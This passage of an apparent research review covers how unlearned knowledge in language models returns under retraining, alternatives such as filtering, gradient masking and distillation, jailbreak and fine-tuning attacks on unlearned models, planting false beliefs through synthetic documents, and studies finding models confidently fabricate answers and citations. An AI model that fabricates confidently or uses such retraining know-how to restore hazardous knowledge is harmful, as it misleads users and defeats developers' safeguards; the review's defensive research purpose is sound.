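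share of the change undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

If retraining had undone 90 percent of the change along one direction, it would have undone only about 2 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The dominant directions are common to many texts, so training on nearly any related text pushes the model along them. The minor directions differ from text to text, so the pushes along them mostly cancel out.

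The dominant directions probably explain part of the fragility of unlearning, but an unlearned model has other weak points. If the dominant directions were the only cause, unlearning restricted to the minor directions should last. Xiao and colleagues tested this with RMU on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6 percent. Unrestricted RMU reduced the score to 28.7 percent, and retraining on other removed questions brought it back to 54.6 percent. When they restricted RMU to the minor directions, the score after retraining was still 53.9 percent. The restriction made a clear difference only when combined with another technique for making unlearning more durable, where it lowered the score after retraining from 50.5 to 43.3 percent.

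### Does the retraining text have to be related?

The text that restores removed knowledge needn't be about the same subject. In one of Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining a model on unrelated fields such as chemistry restored its knowledge of business. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the most important factor is whether the new sentences have the same form as the removed ones.

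The researchers took a version of Llama 2 that had learned a standard set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then compared how retraining on two kinds of text affected whether the model could again give the ten authors' full names. The first kind contained questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, but none that asked for their names. The second contained questions that asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but about different authors.

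Retraining on questions with the same wording consistently brought back more names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions with the same wording restored names within a few steps of retraining, while questions about the same authors restored none, however long the retraining lasted.

The knowledge seems to have come back quickly because unlearning mainly suppressed the words that introduced each answer. Every answer began with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning made the stock phrases improbable faster than it did the names. Retraining on other authors made the phrases probable again, and the model then gave the names too. When the researchers reworded the target questions in many ways before unlearning, the model had to suppress the names themselves.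 After 50 steps of this unlearning, the names didn't return.

Yoon and colleagues also rechecked an earlier benchmark that had found related topics to be the main cause of recovery. The benchmark trained models for one pass through sets of texts that differed in size, so some models got more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave the models equal training and took each model's best score at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, a model recovered about as much from the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" as from descriptions of Harry Potter.

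Yoon and colleagues attribute even the filler text's effect to its form, because it was about as similar to the test questions, character by character, as the other texts were. But all three texts scored below 0.19 on a scale where identical texts score 1, and unrelated text can probably score that high by chance. It seems more likely that almost any further training disturbs a thin layer of suppression, and that matching sentences do so especially efficiently. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest this. They trained the model to unlearn plain statements and then retrained it on multiple-choice questions, so the new text didn't have the form of the removed text, though it did have the form of the test.

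The invented authors are also an unusually favourable case for the argument. The questions about them follow rigid templates, and the model learned the facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that facts learned this way can respond to unlearning differently from facts learned in pretraining. Facts on the web also appear in too many forms for one stock phrase to control access to them all.

Whether topic or form matters more, this is a problem for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. The company can refuse training data about the target knowledge, but it can't easily refuse every harmless set of questions that resembles questions about that knowledge, so a customer could undo the unlearning without meaning to.

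### Models that once knew, and models that never did

If unlearning leaves most of a skill in place, an unlearned model should regain it from less data than a model that never had it. Marosi and Antal tested this with a chess skill, getting out of check. Some of their models had never been trained to predict the replies to check. Others had learned the skill and then lost it. Two groups lost it through continued training without those replies, for 8 million or 64 million tokens, and two unlearned it through gradient ascent or a method like RMU.

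The models had 9.7 million to 163 million parameters, and the researchers compared models with about the same background loss. To correct for different starting scores, they counted a never-taught model's tokens only from the point where it matched the previously taught model's starting score. From there, never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the same level. This held even when the previously taught models had lost the skill only because its examples stopped, so a low score evidently didn't show how quickly a model could learn the skill.

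The contrast was sharper when only a tenth of the withheld replies returned to training. Never-taught models reached the required level in 5 of 13 cases, while models that had once had the skill reached it in 51 of 52. In 26 of those 51 cases, the models had already reached it after a short warm-up that contained none of the replies. When training continued with no replies to check, the models unlearned by gradient ascent put 81 to 91 percent of the relevant probability on legal escapes within 12 steps, while the never-taught models' share changed by less than 3 percentage points. Twelve steps of ordinary chess can't have taught the skill from nothing, so this finding is much the same as Deeb and Roger's, but here the researchers controlled everything the models had ever trained on.

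The gap may be even larger for models trained on filtered data, because these never-taught chess models could still read the replies as part of each game, while a filter would have removed the games themselves.

The advantage of having once known a skill depended on the skill. Models that had never been taught to close rings in chemical strings needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had the skill removed. For choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in web text, the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.7, so in some cases there was no advantage. Grammar was also hard to remove, and ordinary gradient ascent had little effect on it. A version aimed at the specific verb forms left models choosing correctly 61 to 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for models that had never been taught. Much of the skill still showed in the models' choices, so they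 had less hidden skill to recover.

Psychologists call this advantage savings. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) connects savings with people adopted abroad as young children. Adults who were born in Korea and raised in Sweden or the Netherlands, and who have no conscious memory of Korean, relearn its sound contrasts faster than people who never heard the language learn them.

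The researchers imitated this with speech-recognition models. They trained a model on one language, such as German, then switched it abruptly to another, such as French. Within 4,000 training updates, its accuracy in German was no better than it would have been without the audio. After long training in French, it relearned German to a set level in 14 percent fewer steps than a model that had never been trained on German, and in 13 percent fewer than one trained first on English. The advantage came mainly from the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound.

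A saving of 14 percent is much smaller than the savings in the chess models. The speech models were trained on a limited amount of their first language, then on the second until they were fluent. The chess models that lost their skill through neglect trained without its examples for at most 64 million tokens. Luo and colleagues would expect the advantage to shrink with time, as it did for French in their own model. But the internal trace of the first language in the speech models levelled off, so drift may not erase everything.

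Developers can make a model unlearn a subject or filter the subject out of its training data beforehand. Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches for medicine. After unlearning with RMU, their models were much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so RMU would have looked better on an ordinary test. But with further training on medical papers, the RMU models improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered ones improved gradually. The table shows how much of that training each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match an unfiltered one.

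| How the developer withheld medicine | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking of medical tokens | 3 |
| Removal of medical tokens | 13 |

As models grew, the amount of data needed to restore removed knowledge, measured as a share of pretraining data, fell fastest for RMU, an unlearning method. Unlearning therefore became less effective relative to filtering at larger scales, at least up to this size.

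Document filtering leaves a model the most medical text to learn from, and token removal leaves the least. The order of the three filters therefore makes sense if what matters is how much the model has ever learned about the subject.

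## Can knowledge be removed so that it stays removed?

Ordinary unlearning mostly hides knowledge that the parameters still hold, so a little further training can bring it back. Filtering the training data avoids this, but the developer has to find the target text before training, and the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that are about as durable as filtering but still work when some documents are missed, or that work on a model that has already been trained.

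### Setting parameters aside for the target knowledge

If everything a model knew about a subject sat in a known set of parameters, the developer could delete those parameters after training, but ordinary training spreads knowledge through the whole model. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, a method for controlling where knowledge is stored. The gradient is the set of parameter changes that a training step would make, and gradient routing blocks some of those changes depending on the text.

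Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They set aside a small part of each layer for the target knowledge, then treated the training text in three ways:

- On text labelled as target knowledge, the model uses all its parameters to make predictions, but training changes only the set-aside ones.
- On text labelled as safe, the set-aside parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
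- On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and can change any parameter.

After training, the developer sets the set-aside parameters to zero.

Masking handles unlabelled text better than filtering does. Suppose the target is Spanish, and some Spanish documents have no label. A filter would leave them in, and the model would learn Spanish from them. With masking, the set-aside parameters have already learned a lot of Spanish from the labelled documents. They are active when the model trains on an unlabelled Spanish document, and training tends to improve the Spanish they already have instead of building it again in other parameters. This makes them more likely to absorb the Spanish in the next unlabelled document too.

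Shilov and colleagues measured the changes and found that unlabelled target text mainly affected the set-aside parameters, while safe text mainly affected the others. This fits the explanation, but the separation is only a tendency, and some target knowledge still leaks into the rest of the model.

The Spanish example comes from their first experiment. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, set aside about 3 percent of each layer for Spanish, and left a varying share of the Spanish stories unlabeled. When even a few stories were unlabeled, the filtered model got much better at Spanish. The masked model improved more slowly as the share of unlabeled stories grew. At every error rate above zero they tested, it was worse at Spanish than both the filtered model and a model trained with the original form of gradient routing. It was also somewhat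 worse at English than the filtered model.

Deleting parameters can make Spanish words so improbable that a model seems more ignorant than it is. The researchers therefore adjusted each model's general tendency to produce each token before comparing the results.

The original form probably did worse because it blocks the training signal partway through the model, which disturbs the changes to other parameters and still lets target text alter some parameters outside the set-aside part. Masking lets the signal through and blocks only the final changes to parameters.

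Leakage into the rest of the model fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If the trend continued, masking would handle missed documents better in larger models, where those documents would be more dangerous because larger models seem to learn rarer facts. But the models tested were all very small and covered only an eightfold range of sizes, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because so many of its words are different.

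In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia with biology as the target, using labels from an imperfect classifier. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Among models that were equally good at predicting other subjects, the masked model was the worst at biology. Its errors were spread across biology text, not concentrated in a few words. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 percent.

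The researchers then trained each model on biology until it predicted the subject as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was therefore about as durable as strict filtering. Its advantage is that the model can still learn from the medicine and chemistry articles that strict filtering removes.

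Document filtering looks much better here than in Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, where undoing it took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU. A Wikipedia article usually covers one subject, so removing whole articles probably leaves little biology behind, whereas medical remarks are scattered across the web.

A developer must choose the target before training starts, so masking doesn't work on an existing model. But a single training run produces two models, one with the set-aside parameters and one without, so a developer could easily give approved users a fuller model than the public gets.

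### Training a new model to imitate an unlearned one

For a finished model, the most durable option so far is to unlearn the target knowledge and then train a new model to copy the result. Training one model to reproduce another's predictions is called distillation. For each token, it minimises

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the probability that the original gives to the next token w, q(w) is the probability that the copy gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero only when the two models agree completely.

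Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed why the copy has to be a new model. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until the two made almost exactly the same predictions on both languages, so testing its answers could not have revealed that it had ever seen Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

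A third model, which started from random parameters and learned only by imitating the English one, was about as slow to learn Korean as the English model itself. The same thing happened in arithmetic, where the researchers kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division. So a model's output can show perfect unlearning while the knowledge remains in its parameters. A new model trained by imitation learns only what shows in the output it imitates.

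In practice, a developer who wants to remove knowledge has no clean model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the results into new models. The distilled models resisted retraining much better than the unlearned ones, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

A distilled copy can only be as good as the model it is trained to imitate. RMU did worst in arithmetic, where it left the model with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, the skills it was meant to remove. A method that maximised the model's uncertainty about the target skills left it with 80 percent and 1.3 percent. After distillation, the RMU version was also easier to retrain than the other.

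Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

new parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × N

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model, α sets how much damage to do, and β, fixed at 0.1, sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0.6, every parameter shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gets a little noise added. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the damaged model to imitate the unlearned model from before the damage. More damage makes the removal more durable but takes longer to repair.

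At its strongest setting, this method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, because the copy learns how to handle everything else from the unlearned model's predictions.

That is a modest saving for a company that wants to remove something from a model it has already trained. For a company that hasn't started training, filtering is cheaper, because distillation comes on top of the original training run. If the company was going to distil the model anyway, as developers often do to make a smaller, cheaper version, unlearning the target first would add little to the cost.

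Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data and overlaps very little with English, so these tests are weak evidence about removing a subject closely tied to useful science. Lee and colleagues also report that their method made unlearning more durable on the WMDP questions, a harder case.

### Unlearning built to withstand retraining

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning itself harder to reverse, which would be far cheaper than training a new model. Xiao and colleagues designed Minor Component Unlearning to avoid the few dominant directions in a model's activity where retraining easily undoes changes. It removes those directions from the calculation. If h is the model's activity on a token and v₁ to v_K are the directions to ignore, the unlearning objective uses

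h − Σ (h · v_k) v_k

so it mostly pushes on what remains. In the main experiments, K was 8 or 32, out of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B.

With RMU alone, this barely changed the cybersecurity and biology scores after retraining, but it lowered the score on the dates of twentieth-century events from 64.3 to 54.9 percent. It lowered the cybersecurity and biology scores more when the researchers also used an earlier technique that filters the parameter updates in a similar way. Their best results came from adding both techniques to a method that changes the output of part of each layer until it no longer resembles the original. The table gives accuracy in percent on removed facts after retraining on other removed facts. Guessing would score about 25.

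| Facts | Original model | Base method | With filtered updates | With both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 55.8 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 51.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

These are the best figures for unlearning so far, and the model's MMLU score fell by at most slightly more than one point. But most of the improvement came from the earlier technique. On the cybersecurity questions, combining that technique with a third one did even better, at 28.5 percent. The choice of K also mattered, since with K set to 2, the biology score after retraining was 36.7 percent, worse than without the new method.

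The tests were also small. The scores come from a held-out fifth of the questions, about 29 of 144 in biology and 41 of 203 in cybersecurity. The retraining text was a few hundred short sentences, repeated up to 100 times. Someone with a downloaded model could use far more text, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they retrained their filtered models on 300 million tokens.

Xiao and colleagues also tried a harsher attack, retraining the model to reproduce the original model's internal activity, but accuracy stayed below 29 percent on both subjects. They didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, or compressing the model, which can also bring knowledge back.

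Most unlearning methods make the true answer as improbable as possible, which can reward gibberish. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier to recognise whose data an answer seems to come from. They then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to steer the model away from answers that the classifier traced to the removed data.

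For example, when asked a question about an invented author, the original model gave the true book title, and the classifier was almost certain that the answer came from the removed data. A model that had never seen the data made up another title, which scored close to zero. A broken model that repeated the word "keen" scored 0.28. The reward is therefore higher for a plausible answer than for nonsense.

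After unlearning, the model still gave close to as much of the true answers as a model retrained without the removed data, but the method also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Its word overlap with the correct answers about the other authors fell from 0.90 to 0.80. The method worked almost as well with a bad classifier. When the researchers reduced the classifier's accuracy from 88 to 49 percent, their combined score for unlearning and retained knowledge fell only from 0.82 to 0.77.

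When Lu and colleagues retrained the model on the removed facts, it recovered them more slowly than models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a model that had never seen them, so some of the knowledge probably remained. The method took 471 seconds on the invented authors, compared with 31 for gradient ascent and about 1,220 for retraining without them. It also needs the original training data to build the classifier. The model had learned the facts in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts can be much easier to remove than those learned in pretraining.

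Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, show that a method can be very good at resisting prompts and still fail under retraining. BLADE makes the model uncertain about each target token, but stops once the uncertainty is high enough. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss on one token is

max(0, 0.7 × log V − H)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty that reaches log V when every token is equally likely. Once H passes 70 percent of that maximum, the loss is zero and the method leaves the token alone. Between these steps, it trains on retained text to repair any damage.

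On the invented authors, two standard jailbreak prompts recovered the removed answers from a small BLADE model only 2 to 3 percent of the time, and from the weakest alternative about half the time. But one round of retraining on the removed facts cut BLADE's combined score by 69 percent on average, from roughly 0.8 to 0.25. A rival method's score fell by 61 percent. Retraining teaches the model the facts again, so the drop alone doesn't prove that they were still stored.

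A more direct reason to think they were is that BLADE never changes the model's original parameters. It trains small add-on matrices, equal in size to about 0.2 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model, and switching them off restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as an advantage because it makes mistakes easy to reverse. It is one for a company that runs the model itself. A developer who published the weights would at least have to merge the add-ons into them first, so that users couldn't simply switch them off, and the change to the weights would still be small.

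### Burying the truth under false documents

A developer could also try to replace a fact instead of removing it. The usual way is to have a language model write many documents, such as news stories and textbook pages, that all treat the same falsehood as true, and then train the target model on them. Each document makes the model more likely to give the false answer. Someone who wanted the true answer would have to remove the false one, and might not realise it was false.

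O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about the hazardous biology to their filtered training data and found that these gave no clear protection beyond filtering alone. Deeb and Roger's results are also discouraging, since most of the real facts came back even after training on wrong answers. A large and varied set of documents might work better than simply swapping in wrong answers, but it would have to work much better to keep the knowledge from coming back.

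*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested how deeply models hold beliefs implanted in this way. The tests were whether a model used the falsehood in problems several steps removed from it, whether it stood by the falsehood when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the falsehood resembled that for true statements. Beliefs implanted by training on synthetic documents often passed, while those implanted by editing the parameters directly did not. But falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle, and the model represented them differently from things it had really learned.

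Replacing facts with false versions is harder in hazardous science, where many of the target facts follow from general principles that the developer wants to keep. The false versions would conflict with the model's related knowledge. An arbitrary detail, such as a date or a quantity, would be easier to replace. A model that accepts a falsehood may still store the truth, so testing whether it accepts the falsehood doesn't show that the original fact is gone.

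Even if the method worked, it would make the model less honest. A vaccine researcher may act on a confident falsehood, when a refusal would have led them to look elsewhere. Users would also have reason to doubt the model on other subjects, since they couldn't tell where the developer had planted false answers. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend their own model, which sometimes answers questions about removed facts with meaningless symbols, by arguing that an obvious non-answer can be better than a plausible wrong one.

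Filtered models also make things up, as Rathi and Radford's did about medicine. But those errors come from missing knowledge, and a developer can try to train the model to say it doesn't know. Training on false documents is meant to teach the model wrong answers. The unlearning method of Lu and colleagues falls in between, because it rewards invented answers without teaching any particular one.

### Choosing between them

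| Approach | Cost | Effect on retained knowledge | Tolerance of labelling errors | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Under 1% extra computation in O'Brien's experiment | Small measured losses, mostly close to the target | Poor: the model learns from what the filter misses | High for narrow targets, lower for scattered ones |
| Gradient masking | About 6% extra computation | Better than filtering on Wikipedia, slightly worse in the language test | Good: the set-aside parameters absorb much of the missed text | About the same as strict filtering |
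| Distillation after unlearning | 60–80% of a full training run, on top of the original | Depends on the unlearned model | Needs very few labels | Close to perfect filtering at best |
| Resistant unlearning | Far less than retraining | From almost none to clear damage | Mostly untested, though one method coped with a poor classifier | Mixed, and tested on little retraining text |
| False documents | Writing the documents and training on them | May spread errors to related facts | Mostly untested | No clear gain over filtering |

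A developer about to train a model has two realistic options, filtering and gradient masking. Filtering makes more sense when the target is narrow enough that borderline documents can be removed too, because it is simple and has been tested on a much larger model. Masking is more attractive when the target is mixed in with valuable text or the labels are poor. A developer could also combine them by filtering out documents clearly about the target and routing doubtful ones to the set-aside parameters. This would keep the worst material out of the full model as well, though the experiments described here didn't test the combination.

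For a model that already exists, distillation is better supported by evidence, but resistant unlearning takes less compute. If the developer keeps the weights private, a low-compute unlearning method may be enough, because users can only send prompts, and BLADE holds up well against those. The developer would still have to be careful about letting customers fine-tune the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, none of the low-compute methods has withstood a serious attempt at retraining.

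Some of these methods have much more evidence at realistic scale than others. O'Brien's filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The gradient-masking experiments used models of up to 254 million parameters, and the main distillation experiments used models of 100 million parameters and at most 2 billion tokens. Resistant unlearning has been tried on models of up to 9 billion parameters, including on facts from ordinary pretraining, but only with small sets of questions. Gradient masking and distillation, which come closest to matching filtering, therefore have the least evidence from large models.

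## Does a model's sense of knowing match what it was trained on?

People will still ask a model about subjects its developer has kept out of it, whatever the method. Rathi and Radford trained models on data with medical content filtered out, and those models still answered health questions, mostly incorrectly. A safer model would detect that it had never learned the subject and tell users so. To do that, it needs some internal signal of what it learned in training.

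### Four ways to measure it

Researchers read a model's sense of knowing in four main ways:

- They ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This is its stated confidence.
- They take the probability that the model gave to its answer. If the answer has several tokens, they usually average the log-probabilities, so that a long answer doesn't look doubtful just because it is long.
- They ask the same question many times, with some randomness, and see how often the answers agree. One version, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. Ten matching answers give 0 bits, and an even split between two answers gives 1 bit.
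- They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right.

A probe can measure the feeling of knowing directly because it can work on the question alone, before the model has written anything. The other methods usually judge a particular answer.

Much of this work follows Kadavath and colleagues. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, 2026) describes two measures they introduced in 2022. P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated before it tries. To produce P(IK), Kadavath's team added an extra output to the model and trained that output on how often the model had answered questions correctly.

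A model's confidence scores can be good in two ways. They are well calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that answers with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. A model that gave 99 percent confidence to every right answer and 98 percent to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be very badly calibrated.

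Poor calibration is easier to fix. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) divided a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For GPT-4o, the best constant was 4.1, which shrinks odds of 1,000 to 1 between two options to about 5 to 1. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too extreme, even though they separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

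A model's stated confidence often doesn't match the probability it assigns to its answer. In the four main models Kumaran tested, the correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) also found a weak relationship, which varied between sets of questions. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the two needn't match. A model that is 60 percent sure of an answer will be right most often if it always gives that answer. It would then give the answer with 100 percent probability, even though the answer has only a 60 percent chance of being right.

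Grouping answers by meaning avoids some of this trouble. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models measured this way were calibrated surprisingly often, but only in certain settings and for certain types of question.

### A familiar name without the facts

A model's sense of knowing an answer may come from recognising the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded to one group but not the other.

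One feature in the smaller model responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", while another responded to the invented titles *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features responded this way for all four kinds of entity. The features also indicated that most of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended were unfamiliar.

These features influence whether the model answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the feature for unfamiliar names, it declined almost every question. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this signal, it declined far fewer. The unaltered model declined a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the feature for familiar names. They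 had found both features in the version of Gemma that had not been fine-tuned for chat, so fine-tuning probably taught the model to treat an existing sign of unfamiliarity as a reason to decline.

But these features track people and things, not separate facts about them. A model could recognise the novelist from the earlier example and have learned about two of her books, but not where she lives. If recognising her name makes the model less likely to decline to answer, it may invent an address.

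Filtering can create this situation. A filter that removes only statements of where the novelist lives leaves her name in the book reviews. Removing everything about her would also remove the familiarity. Unlearning may have a similar problem. Gradient ascent didn't strengthen the features for unfamiliar names, so the model may lack the signal that would lead it to decline to answer.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and found that they learned in three stages. The models first learned how common each birthplace, employer and other detail was across the whole population. They then stopped improving for a while, and the more people there were in the data, the longer this lasted. Finally, they learned which details belonged to which person, and at the same time they began making overconfident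 predictions about people who weren't in the training data.

Suppose the biographies mention 200 birthplaces equally often. In the first two stages, the best a model can do is give each city a probability of 0.5%, which is also the right response to an unfamiliar name. In the third stage, it learns to predict a specific city from each name. It then probably does the same for unfamiliar names, putting most of its probability on one city without any evidence for it.

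Gemma's ability to notice unfamiliar names is compatible with this. In Zucchet's biographies, every name came with a full set of facts, so the models had no examples from which to learn that an unfamiliar name could be a reason for doubt. Gemma was trained on ordinary web text, where many names appear once with little explanation, and its developers also fine-tuned it on examples of declining to answer.

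### When researchers know what the model saw

To control exposure, Suslov fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, on nearly 156,000 questions and answers about invented people, covering details such as their birth years, street addresses and housemates. After five passes through the data, the model correctly answered all 384 sampled training questions.

Suslov then trained a separate classifier on the model's internal activity at the end of a question. The classifier predicted whether the question was about people whose biographies the model had trained on (shown), people left out of the training (unshown), or both (mixed). Different versions were right 67 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for always answering "shown". The table gives the results for one version that used only internal activity.

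| Type of question | Shown | Unshown | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.5% | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| Open recall | 50.9% | 52.8% | 28.7% |
| All, including a few requests for full biographies | 70.1% | 74.5% | 52.5% |

Most of the success came from yes-or-no questions. On open questions, this version was right 47 percent of the time overall, compared with 39 percent for always answering "shown". A yes-or-no question probably gives the model more to recognise, because it contains a name and a claimed fact, such as an address, while an open question usually gives only the name.

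Mixed questions may be difficult because the classifier had to judge the whole question at once, and part of it was familiar. Suslov also gave some versions of the classifier direct access to the model's weights, but they were only 44 to 46 percent accurate on mixed questions.

The model had learned its training questions very well, so poor memory is unlikely to explain these results. But they show only what one outside classifier could extract from a very small model. A larger model might have a clearer internal record, or a better classifier might find one in this model.

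Exposure is harder to trace in ordinary pretraining data. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often entities appeared in open training corpora and how often each of their names did. It compared these counts with the models' accuracy, but this doesn't show whether the models' confidence follows the same pattern.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied where a model's stated confidence comes from. For each question, they searched the model's training data for ten examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. They then estimated which examples had more influence on the model's score by comparing how training on each would change the model.

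The examples about the subject had more influence in only about 44 percent of comparisons in the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, compared with about 59 percent in the 7-billion-parameter version. Some of the examples that influenced the larger model were unrelated to the question except for containing words like "confidence". The larger model may therefore have learned how people express confidence without learning when it is justified. These estimates are noisy, though, and the researchers' search relied on shared words, so it could have missed relevant text worded differently.

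### Are models most confident when they make things up?

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, when asked how confident they were in their answers, tended to state more confidence in fabricated answers than in correct ones. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so if we took one correct answer and one fabricated answer at random, the model would be more confident in the fabrication about two times in three.

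Other studies found the opposite. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, asked five models each question 32 times and called a fact "highly known" if a model answered correctly at least 85 percent of the time. They compared this with the probability the model assigned to a single answer. Kumaran and colleagues used difficult factual questions with four options, and *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) used Brazilian university entrance exams.

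| Study | Measure of confidence | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Anand | Stated confidence | Half answerable, half invented or unanswerable | AUROC 0.28–0.36 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Answer probability | Facts with real answers | Over 88% highly known when the probability was at least 0.90 |
| Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o | Answer probability | Difficult multiple choice | AUROC 0.90 |
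| Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Answer probability | Difficult multiple choice | AUROC 0.62 |
| *Alvorada-Bench* | Stated uncertainty | Entrance exams | Over 90% right when uncertainty was lowest |

One difference is that Zhou and Kumaran used answer probabilities, while Mason and Anand asked the models to report their confidence. Stated confidence can be a poor guide to correctness even on ordinary questions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that fine-tuned models mostly gave high confidence scores whether or not they were right. But that would push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than far below it, and the entrance exam results show that stated uncertainty can also be useful.

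The difference in questions probably matters more. Every question in Kumaran's study had a correct answer among the options, so the models never had to recognise that something didn't exist. Half of Mason and Anand's questions were about things like invented people, fictional diseases and future events. The models reported more uncertainty about private matters and future events, but they were most confident about plausible inventions, such as a medical syndrome with a made-up name. A model could therefore be good at ranking its answers to real questions and still be overconfident about a made-up one that looks familiar.

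The inversion may also come partly from the scoring. In their other tests, Mason and Anand measured how well a signal separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right answers from wrong ones. The models' replies were acceptable 75.8 percent of the time, counting a refusal as acceptable if the question had no answer. Half the questions were answerable, so even if the models got all of those right, they must have responded acceptably to more than half of the unanswerable ones.

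A model that says it is very sure an invented treaty never existed is right. If Mason and Anand also scored stated confidence by type of question, they would have counted such replies as confident fabrications. They describe the result as a relationship between confidence and accuracy, but the paper doesn't include the full prompt or the detailed results needed to check this.

Mason and Anand got better results from the entropy of each model's predictions as it wrote a reply. This measure had an AUROC of 0.757 for separating answerable from unanswerable questions. When they used entropy to choose 30 percent of the replies for checking, and replaced the fabrications they found with refusals, accuracy rose from 75.8 to 90.2 percent. Choosing replies by length alone raised it to 87.6 percent. Much of the benefit therefore didn't require access to the model's probabilities.

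Entropy failed on citations because the models were more certain when inventing them than when recalling real ones, possibly because a plausible surname and year are easy to produce, while a real citation requires specific details. This is a more convincing example of inverted confidence, but it covers only citations.

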